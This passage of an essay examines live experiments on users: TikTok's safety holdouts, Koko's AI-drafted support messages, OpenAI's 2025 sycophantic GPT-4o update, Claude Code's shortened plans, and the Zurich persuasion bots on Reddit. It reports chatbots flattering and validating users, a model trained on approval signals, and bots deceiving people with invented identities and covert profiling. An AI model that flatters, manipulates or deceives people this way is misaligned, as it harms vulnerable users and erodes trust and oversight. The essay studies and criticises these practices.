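People still showed this aversion under the stricter comparison in every scenario except driverless cars. Across all five scenarios, 24% of people objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while many others preferred the experiment to both policies.

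Later replications did not settle the dispute. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reported seven replications with 5,200 people in total and found too little evidence of a common pattern. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that the one direct replication had reproduced the aversion, and that the other six had changed so many details at once that nobody could tell which ones mattered.

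In the German study *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025), participants chose how to encourage 200 low-income households to replace old refrigerators, knowing that their choice might take effect. One option was to run an experiment. Among people judging a hypothetical version, 39% called the experiment the most moral option, but 72% of the 500 people making the real choice picked it, as did 67% of 75 policymakers and practitioners. People seem willing to set aside moral doubts when they can see what an experiment would teach them. However, they were deciding for other people and might have chosen differently if the experiment had been on them.

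Together, the studies suggest that some people dislike experiments as such, but that wording and setting matter a great deal. They don't show that most criticism of Facebook came from an illusion.

### When the argument fails

Even if the inconsistency is real, people could remove it either by objecting less to experiments or by demanding more say when companies impose untested changes on everyone. Meyer and colleagues themselves accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent to untested policies. Hidden tests also differ from general changes in practice, because users can notice a general change and complain about it together.

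Facebook's experiment is a borderline case. The feed already left out many posts, and in 2012 researchers disagreed about whether friends' good news cheered people up or made them feel worse. But users put up with the filter because it is supposed to show them the posts they will find most relevant. They would probably have objected if Facebook had announced that it would hide much of their friends' good news from all users to see whether users became gloomier. If so, the objection to that half of the experiment does not depend on random assignment.

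The dating site OkCupid is a clearer example. In 2014 it revealed that it had lied to some users about how compatible they were, to see whether the suggestion alone would make them get on. Meyer and colleagues attribute the resulting criticism to the A/B illusion, while Dietvorst and colleagues think people were objecting to the lie. Dietvorst's explanation seems right, since it would be wrong for a dating site to lie to all its customers about their matches, and lying to a random sample only reduces the number of people it wrongs. The A/B illusion argument also doesn't excuse a company that withholds a protection it has good reason to believe works, which is the concern about TikTok's tests of its safety features.

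## TikTok's tests that withheld safety features

TikTok's algorithm picks videos by predicting what each user will watch. Someone who lingers on sad videos may get more of them until they fill the feed, a pattern known as a filter bubble. In 2021 TikTok changed the algorithm to break up such runs. That December it announced it was testing ways to interrupt repeated videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, which it said could be "problematic if viewed in clusters".

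By early 2022 about 90% of American users had the safer version. TikTok kept the other 10%, roughly 15 million people, on the old one as a holdout group to measure how the change affected use of the app. Olivia Carville revealed the test in a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation published on 4 August 2026. The newsletter post *The Headline Shook Me* reproduces the investigation in full.

### The internal review

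Carville's main source was a confidential 14-page review that TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023. Businessweek had asked the company about a 16-year-old boy from New York State who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly placed his account in the holdout group on 25 January, less than a month before his death.

The staff examined 7,563 videos that TikTok had served to him in his last two weeks. They found that 73% had themes such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness and sadness over a break-up, but did not violate TikTok's rules. Almost 10% of the videos did violate the rules, which ban content that promotes or normalises suicide or self-harm. The staff concluded that his account had fallen into a filter bubble and that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design".

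This does not establish that the test caused his death. Nobody knows what he would have watched with the safeguard on, or whether it would have made a difference to him. The 73% figure covers a broad category that includes ordinary videos about relationships, and TikTok should have removed the videos that violated its rules whichever version he had. But the company had left a child without a protection against the kind of feed he received, and it examined his account only when a journalist asked, 13 months after he died.

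TikTok told Businessweek, without giving details, that this was a routine test of whether its safety changes were working as intended and that it had since refined how it runs such tests. In their review, staff described the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics (Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*). The two accounts are compatible, since one test can measure both safety and engagement. But TikTok has not published any results showing how much harmful content the safeguard prevented.

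### New York's placebo allegations

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has accused TikTok of a more deceptive kind of test involving Algo Refresh, a tool that lets people reset their recommendations to escape unwanted content. A court unsealed the allegations on 7 October 2026, according to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026).

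James alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave some users who tried to switch on the tool a version that didn't work. The tests allegedly involved thousands of users, including teenagers and children, who believed they had reset their feeds when nothing had changed. According to the complaint, TikTok compared them with users who got the working tool to see how long each group stayed on the app and how the reset affected advertising revenue.

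In an internal chat, a product manager for digital well-being allegedly objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. It said in a public statement that, "like most companies, we regularly test new products and features" to understand how they work in the real world. According to Carville and Mekelburg (2026), in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*, the company confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them.

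People who press a reset button may use the app differently just because they expect a better feed. A placebo group lets researchers separate that effect from the effect of the reset itself. Drug trials use placebos for the same scientific reason, but patients are told beforehand that they might receive one and agree to it. If New York is right, TikTok gave its users no such warning.

These users had also asked for help, and someone who believes that a reset has worked has less reason to try something else, such as blocking certain topics or closing the app. TikTok could have told people that the reset might take a few days, then randomly varied the delay. This way, it could have measured what the reset did without misleading anyone who wanted it, although it could not have isolated the effect of expecting the reset to work.

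### When is it fair to withhold a safeguard?

Medical researchers justify giving two groups different treatments by appealing to equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better for the people in the trial. If nobody knows whether a new drug helps, patients in the control group lose nothing they could reasonably have expected to gain. The same reasoning applies to most holdouts. For example, a company that does not know whether users will prefer a new menu can fairly keep some users on the old one for a while.

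Equipoise is much harder to claim for a change meant to prevent harm. TikTok had publicly acknowledged the danger of repetitive content, and senators had questioned the company about it in October 2021. The split also suggests TikTok expected the change to help. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* contrasts the split with Google's practice of trying new features on a small group before expanding them.

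TikTok could reply that a well-intended safeguard may not work. In its own tests, a tool that prompted users after 60 minutes reduced daily use only from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). A filter for sad content could do harm if it also hid survivors' stories that lonely people found helpful. Without a control group, TikTok might have kept a useless or harmful feature because it believed the feature worked.

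That is a good reason to run some kind of test, but only if TikTok was uncertain about what was best for users. Whether a safer feed would reduce engagement is a business question, and uncertainty about it does not create equipoise. If TikTok meant to keep the safeguard whatever happened to engagement, measuring that effect did little for the people in the holdout. If it was prepared to weaken the safeguard to protect engagement, it was weighing their safety against its commercial interests.

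The company can also say that it took nothing away, because the holdout group kept the feed that everyone had used before. This would be a reasonable defence of a short, staged rollout, in which engineers check for faults before releasing new software to everyone. The defence is weaker once 90% of users have the safeguard. Patients in a control group normally get the standard treatment rather than an older one, and by early 2022 the safer feed was standard on TikTok.

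### Monitoring committees and stopping rules

Equipoise can disappear during a trial as results come in. Large or risky clinical trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, whose independent experts examine the results while the trial is running. They can see which group is doing better even when the doctors and patients cannot, and they can recommend stopping the trial early.

Monitoring committees usually follow stopping rules fixed in advance. A trial might end if deaths in one group exceed those in the other by a set margin, or if the new treatment is so clearly better that withholding it is no longer fair. The margin has to be wide at first because frequent checking produces false alarms. If the treatments are equally good and a committee checks five times at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once.

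TikTok could have adapted this with little effort. Its staff could have counted how often each group received long runs of videos about self-harm, and given everyone the safeguard once the holdout group was clearly receiving more. With 15 million people in the group, any important difference would probably have shown up within days.

A second rule could have protected individual users by switching the safeguard on automatically for any account whose feed passed a set limit. Many drug trials have a similar rule that allows "rescue" treatment for a patient whose condition deteriorates. Analysts could still have counted those users in their original group, which would have kept the comparison fair but made the measured effect somewhat smaller.

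TikTok's staff recommended changes only in the March 2023 review. They advised shrinking the holdout to less than 1% of users and keeping each person in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. An update to the review warned that a group one-tenth the size still left at least 1.8 million Americans "at risk for falling into bubbles".

A seven-day test is a big improvement, but it may not be safe for everyone. When the Wall Street Journal set up automated accounts to study TikTok in 2021, one that engaged with posts about depression was receiving mostly sad videos after about 36 minutes. A shorter test does more to limit how long someone stays in a bubble than to reduce the chance of entering one, so a rule for individual accounts would still be useful.

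### How many people did the test need?

Detecting a small effect takes large groups, because differences between people can hide it. Researchers usually want a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the change does nothing (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the power).

Let *d* be the effect in standard deviations, as in the Facebook results. With *n* people in each of two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) in the same units. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% power. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives *n* = 15.7/*d*², or about 16/*d*².

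To turn this into minutes, suppose, purely for illustration, that daily time on TikTok has a standard deviation of 100 minutes.

| Effect to detect (*d*) | People needed in each group | Change in average daily use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 2 minutes |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 1 minute |
| 0.005 | 640,000 | 30 seconds |
| 0.001 | 16 million | 6 seconds |

Detecting an effect of 0.005 standard deviations, a quarter of the largest effect in Facebook's emotional contagion study, takes about 640,000 people per group. TikTok's holdout group was more than 23 times that size. TikTok needed even fewer people than the table suggests because its groups were unequal. When one group is far larger than the other, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, which then needs only about 8/*d*² people. For this effect, that is 320,000 people, or 0.2% of TikTok's American users.

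With 15 million people in one group and 135 million in the other, TikTok could detect an effect of about 0.0008 standard deviations. Under the same assumption about the standard deviation, that is less than five seconds a day.

Such precision may be worth money to a company this size. If half its users open the app on a given day, an effect of 0.0008 standard deviations changes that day's number by roughly 60,000 people across the country. TikTok may also have wanted separate results for particular groups. But if teenagers were a tenth of its users, a random holdout of 3.2 million would have included 320,000 teenagers, enough to detect an effect of 0.005 standard deviations among them.

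A very large holdout group would be easier to explain if TikTok had been looking for a rare harm, such as an increase in self-injury. But the company could then have counted the harm only after it had happened to people in that group. Researchers can avoid much of this harm by measuring an earlier warning sign, such as how many harmful videos people receive, which is common enough to compare in a far smaller sample.

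The length of the test has a better justification. A safer feed might bore people at first but keep them longer in the end, and a one-week test would miss that. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that the test ran for up to a year. TikTok could have studied slow effects in a small group of consenting adults instead of leaving the same millions of people without the safeguard for months. The company has not publicly explained why it needed both so many people and so much time.

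### Why were minors included?

A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Businessweek that such tests are common in the industry, but this one should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. He worked there when the test began but did not know about it.

There is a reasonable argument for including young people in research. Doctors long treated children with medicines tested mainly on adults, and a safeguard designed partly for teenagers may also work differently on them than on adults. If TikTok had tested only adults, it might have learned little about the users it was most worried about.

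American rules for federally supported research allow studies on children under extra conditions. Researchers normally need a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. If a study carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit, the rules limit the risk much more strictly than they do for adults. These rules did not bind TikTok, but a review board applying them would have asked about permission, risk and benefit, and would have had trouble finding any benefit to a 16-year-old from being in the holdout group.

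TikTok could have given all teenagers the safeguard and still included them in testing, either by comparing a stricter version with a milder one or by comparing their feeds before and after the change. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence because other things change too, but combined with a randomised test on adults, it would probably have been enough to decide whether to keep the feature.

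### The senators' questions and the New York case

On 19 August 2026 Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent TikTok 13 questions in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026). They accepted that testing whether a safety measure works is common practice, but called the decision to withhold this one "depraved". They asked who approved the test, whether anyone assessed the risks first, and whether TikTok considered excluding minors. They also asked for the unredacted review, the test's results, and a list of every American experiment since 2019 that had withheld or weakened a protection.

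The senators' deadline was 1 September. TikTok did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the letter, and no reply to the senators appears to have become public. The day after the deadline, Roman (2026) reported in *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* that Blumenthal was still demanding answers.

In 2023 a House committee asked TikTok to list all cases in which A/B testing of its algorithm had harmed users. The company replied that its content rules also apply during tests. It did not mention the holdout, although its staff had finished their review two months earlier.

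The boy's parents had no better access. In June 2026 the Arkansas attorney general, who is also suing TikTok, asked to question the boy's father and show him the review. TikTok objected that the father had no knowledge of the documents and that they contained confidential discussions, and a judge agreed. A debriefing would have given the family this information directly. A judge dismissed the parents' lawsuit in 2025 after TikTok invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from much liability for what users post. Their appeal was pending in August 2026.

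New York is suing under consumer-protection law, so its case depends largely on what TikTok told users about safety, and the state does not have to show that the tests broke any research rule. James sued in October 2024 and added the claims about testing at the end of August 2026. She wants TikTok to give up profits from advertising to young New Yorkers and pay $5,000 for each violation, according to *People v TikTok Inc* (2026). That order, which New York Supreme Court issued in March, made the company hand over more financial records. The case was still pending in October.

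New York's case may never produce a ruling on the placebo tests. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that TikTok settled a similar case with Alabama in September for $116.2 million and will pay another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. That gives Alabama a reason to encourage other states to settle. If New York settled, TikTok might change its product and pay a large sum without a court deciding whether it may give a teenager a safety tool that does nothing.

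## Live tests of how chatbots behave

Chatbot companies also compare versions of their products on live users, some of whom are asking for help with their most serious problems. The versions can differ in how warmly they answer, how readily they agree and how much they explain.

### Koko's AI-written support messages

Koko is a free mental health service that connects people in distress with other users through apps such as Discord and Telegram. As Edwards explains in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, a bot asks a few multiple-choice questions and passes the person's worry to a stranger, who replies anonymously. In October 2022 Koko let these helpers use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to draft their replies. The helpers could edit each draft, send it unchanged or reject it. About 4,000 people got support this way, in some 30,000 messages.

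Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, wrote on Twitter in January 2023 that people had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones, and that response times had halved. But he said the approach "didn't work" once people found out that a machine had helped to write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from people seeking help and told them later.

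Morris said they had misread him, and that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He told Gizmodo, for *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that Koko explained the bot when people joined and that every assisted message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If so, Koko did not conceal the AI outright, but the label still gave users little notice. They already knew the bot for asking them questions, so they might not have realised that it could also write sympathetic messages. Koko also promised "real people who truly get you" on its Discord page. The only choice Morris described for recipients was whether to read the message.

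He also defended the lack of ethical review. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), he argued that a university could have run the same test as exempt research, because it added no risk, deceived nobody and collected no identifying information. He also had no plans to publish a study. Koko did not need a review board's approval, and Gizmodo and Edwards corrected articles that had overstated what the law required.

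The comparison with a university is weaker than Morris suggested. Under the Common Rule, people can be human subjects even if researchers never learn their names. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions covers only adults who agree in advance, and most people who have used Koko's services are adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023). Morris publicly announced the findings with a significance level, which weakens any argument that the test wasn't research because no publication was planned. A board might have found another exemption or granted a waiver, but it would probably have asked for a clearer label first.

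In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the bioethicist Art Caplan called for clear consent and review by an independent committee whenever a test involves people with mental health problems. Koko said its clinical advisory board would discuss ethics-board approval for future work. That discussion was overdue, since Motherboard, Vice's technology section, reported that Koko had run a separate suicide-prevention experiment in 2022 as "nonhuman subjects research".

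Nobody has shown that the GPT-3 messages hurt anyone. A person read each one before sending it, which was a real safeguard. Koko ended the test after a few days because the messages felt "sterile". Koko also learned less from the test than the ratings suggest. Helpers chose when to use a GPT-3 draft, so the messages written with and without one may have answered different kinds of problems. And a high rating shows only that the recipient liked the message, not that they felt better a week later.

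### How OpenAI released a sycophantic chatbot

OpenAI relied on similar evidence in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users talked to. The new version was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that pursues people's approval above all else, often by flattering or agreeing with them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

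To make an update, OpenAI first trains an existing model to imitate ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

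The update then went through several checks:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
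| Small A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI launched the update because its test results were good, even though a few testers were uneasy about it, and later described the launch as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

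OpenAI had not told users about the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its account doesn't mention telling the people in the A/B test either. Still, the test was more cautious than the release, since it exposed only a small number of people to the new personality rather than everyone. Objecting only to the test would be roughly the mistake that Michelle Meyer calls the A/B illusion. OpenAI's error was measuring the wrong things and then trusting the result.

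OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and announce even subtle updates. For some launches, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users would try the model and comment on it before release. It is unclear whether this phase ever ran. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised more ways for users to test models before deployment.

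### What employees and lawsuits have added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) includes important details that OpenAI's account leaves out. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said the winning version, known internally as HH, had made people more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The daily and weekly return rate had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks it because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

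The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the workplace messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had a specific complaint, and overruling it is harder to excuse than overruling a vague feeling.

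The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to its late-March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seemed to consider too sycophantic, since he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept that version as the default to preserve the version's gains in science and coding. GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced it in August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show what the April update did, since the update lasted only a few days. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before its release. His parents' complaint, which their law firm Edelson PC (2026) describes as the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, concerns GPT-4o more generally. It alleges that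 the model made him psychologically dependent and validated his suicidal thoughts.

California's courts have since grouped a dozen cases in San Francisco. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original motion involve deaths, including those of two teenagers. Tech Justice Law, which is involved in bringing some of the cases, explains in its *Case Update* that the court will handle the pretrial stages together because the cases share questions of fact and law. In late November 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

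Eight states filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The complaints share long identical passages, and many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix (2026)). The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

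These lawsuits all concern a finished product, so a court could find that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly without ruling on whether it may test a new personality on users without their knowledge. The cases might still make the April test data public, which would show whether anyone looked for harm.

### A shorter plan in Claude Code

An unannounced test can also be fairly harmless. Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, and many of its users pay $20 to $200 a month. In its plan mode, the assistant sets out what it intends to do before it changes the code, so that the user can correct it. In March 2026 one subscriber asked why the plans had become so terse. The assistant reported instructions to keep them under 40 lines, leave out sections on context and "delete prose, not file paths". The subscriber complained publicly about silent experiments on users.

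The Anthropic engineer responsible for the test replied that the instructions for plan mode had barely changed since older models that needed more guidance. The engineer suspected that shorter plans would let people do the same work while hitting their usage limits less often. The test had several variants, and a few thousand people, including the subscriber, had received the most drastic one. Early results showed little effect on the limits, so the engineer had ended the test.

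This was much less serious than ChatGPT's flattery, since a poor plan wastes time and a programmer can usually spot one. The test was partly meant to benefit users, and a named person answered for it in the same discussion. But the engineer acknowledged that plans help users feel confident about what the model is about to do. Cutting plans short makes it harder for users to supervise the model, and the number of usage-limit hits would not measure that effect.

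The harm also varies between users in ways the engineer could not have known. One user wrote that unexpected behaviour from the assistant could leave them unable to function for hours or even days, and that they had spent hundreds of hours building a system to protect themselves. Others worried about customers who use language models in hiring. If a company tested a new version on those customers without notice, job applicants could get different treatment depending on which version read their application, and neither they nor the employer would know about the test.

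Anthropic could have told users that it was testing shorter plans and let them switch back. Knowing about the test would hardly have changed how often they ran into usage limits, so disclosure would have been, in the Belmont commission's terms, inconvenient at most. Several users asked for such tests to be opt-in.

### A trial that asked for consent

OpenAI had already studied a chatbot's personality openly. In May 2024 it demonstrated a voice mode that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers thanked it more often than they thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you". OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find out how such a chatbot affects people over time.

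For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or any topic). Every week, participants filled in established questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

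An outside ethics board approved the trial. Participants explicitly consented to the researchers' use of their data and conversations, and OpenAI removed personal details before passing these to MIT. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support. The researchers monitored daily use for extreme cases and found none. They had registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result by switching to a more favorable measure. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the questions.

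Screening was lighter. Participants had to be over 18 and fluent in English, which alone would not keep out someone prone to delusions. The team paid $100 for completing the full study. Unless it also paid people who left early, anyone who felt worse in the third week had a financial reason to stay. Even so, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) finished.

The differences between groups were small. This table shows the main ones after four weeks, in points on each questionnaire's scale:

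| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Contact with people (0–5) | Dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | −0.04 | None reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal rather than open topics | +0.03 | None reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

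The engaging voice did not make people more dependent and seemed slightly better than text at ordinary levels of use. The clearest warning, in the last row, is that people who used the chatbot more ended up somewhat lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't prove that the extra time caused the harm. People whose month was going badly may have talked more.

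Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't say whether using one for a month is better than not using one. The high dropout rate could also have skewed the results. If people who disliked the experience left, the remaining 981 would make it look better than it was. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, while some of the people in the crisis cases talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. A careful ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers have volunteers use a chatbot that much.

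The paper is dated 25 March 2025, a month before OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update. So the company already had questionnaires that measured emotional dependence, and evidence that dependence rose with heavy use. In its account of the update, OpenAI admitted that its pre-launch checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. In the A/B test, more frequent use counted in the new version's favour.

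### Why a chatbot's character is harder to test than a button

Unlike a button, which has much the same effect each time someone presses it, a chatbot can have an effect that builds up, because each reply responds to what came before and features such as memory carry details from one conversation into the next. A user who hears once that a business idea is promising may dismiss the praise, but weeks of agreement could persuade the same person to quit a job. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A test that asks people to rate single answers won't detect these problems. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

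The people most at risk are also rare and difficult to recognise. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 people. Such signs don't show that the chatbot caused the symptoms. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the number at risk could be much larger, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. A company can't easily exclude these people from a live test, since many have no diagnosis and few would tell a chatbot about one.

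Ratings can miss them. Suppose a company gives 100,000 people the old version and 100,000 the new one, and the new one doubles the rate of such signs from 0.07% to 0.14%, which is 70 extra people. If all 70 switched from approving of the chatbot to disapproving, the approval rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points. Two identical groups of this size would typically differ by about 0.2 points through luck, so nobody would notice the drop.

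Counting the signs directly would give 140 cases against 70, a gap far too large to be chance. With only 10,000 people in each group, the count would be about 14 against 7, which could well be chance. A small test exposes fewer people to possible harm, but it may miss a rare harm before the company releases the new version to everyone.

The example also assumes that people dislike what harms them, which isn't always true. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that they are a genius may well press thumbs-up and come back the next day. In April 2025, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check the result, so the A/B test was likely to reward the fault that training had introduced.

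### Live tests, offline tests and volunteers

Developers can reply that tests without users will always miss something, because people use chatbots in ways that no laboratory anticipates. OpenAI wrote that it had seen much less reliance on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that real-world use helps it find problems such as a change in tone. The April episode partly supports this, since the offline evaluations looked good and complaints from ordinary users exposed the flattery within two days.

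It supports the opposite view at least as well. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something was wrong before the release, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Researchers can also simulate long conversations with people in distress, as the MIT lab later did with GPT-5, without putting anyone at risk. These methods would probably have caught the April problem. Live testing is easier to justify for studying how real people change over weeks, which simulated users can't show. But such a test has to measure that change, and OpenAI's A/B test relied on ratings and usage.

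Opt-in testing would let developers study real users who know they are part of a test. A company could invite adults to join, tell them that the chatbot's personality may change over the next month, and let them return to the usual version whenever they like. It could still assign volunteers to versions at random. It could also withhold the details of the changes, as researchers do when participants agree in advance to a study involving deception. The company could also ask volunteers about sleep, dependence and contact with friends, which would seem intrusive in an ordinary product test.

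But volunteers are not typical users. They may be more enthusiastic about AI and quicker to spot a flaw, or some may be so attached to the chatbot that they want every new version. A good result among them wouldn't prove that a model is safe for a lonely 16-year-old. The company would still need to release it gradually, look for signs of distress as well as approval, and decide in advance what results would make it stop. For a modest change such as Claude Code's shorter plans, a test channel that people can join and leave would probably be enough.

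## The secret AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

No law required Koko or OpenAI to take their live tests to an ethics board. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich did consult one before testing chatbots on the public, but they did not follow much of its advice. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, to see how well a language model could change people's minds.

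People on this forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Direct replies to the post must challenge some part of the view. The original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider, which gives researchers a public record of apparent persuasion.

### How the bots worked

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' extended abstract, describes their method. Software filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model picked one in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers wrote that one of them had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

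| Condition | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12% to 23%) |
| Personalised | The post and the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13% to 25%) |
| Community-aligned | The post, plus extra training on past replies that had won deltas | 9% (5% to 14%) |
| Human users, for comparison | | 3% (2% to 3%) |

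For the personalised replies, a separate model guessed each poster's characteristics from their last 100 posts and comments. The bots replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers left out those later deleted, leaving a sample of 478. The bots posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The researchers concluded that their bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison probably favours the AI. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. Many human replies were presumably written quickly, whereas each bot reply was chosen from 16 candidates. The researchers found that the speed of the bots' replies did not explain the gap. They also compared the bots with individual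 users who commented often, and the personalised condition did better than 99% of them. The bots were clearly good at winning deltas, but the exact multiple means little.

The profiling made no detectable difference. Personalised replies did about one percentage point better than generic ones, but with roughly 160 posts in each condition, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. Dropping more than half the posts made smaller differences harder to detect.

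### What the researchers hid

The forum bans undisclosed AI, so users reasonably believed they were arguing with other people. This deception was the hardest to avoid, because people may judge a reply differently if they know a machine wrote it.

The invented life stories are much harder to justify, because readers who can check a fact or answer an argument can hardly question a stranger about being abused. One bot posted as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

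The stories also weakened the research. If a bot with a false history wins a delta, nobody can tell whether its argument or its supposed experience persuaded the reader. The researchers could have told the models not to claim personal experience and still measured their persuasiveness. Their abstract doesn't mention the invented identities or how often the bots used them. Yet if someone on the team did review every comment, that person read and approved the story about statutory rape.

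The researchers also hid the profiling. People who mention their home town in one Reddit thread and their politics in another don't expect a stranger to combine the two to win an argument with them, even though the posts are public.

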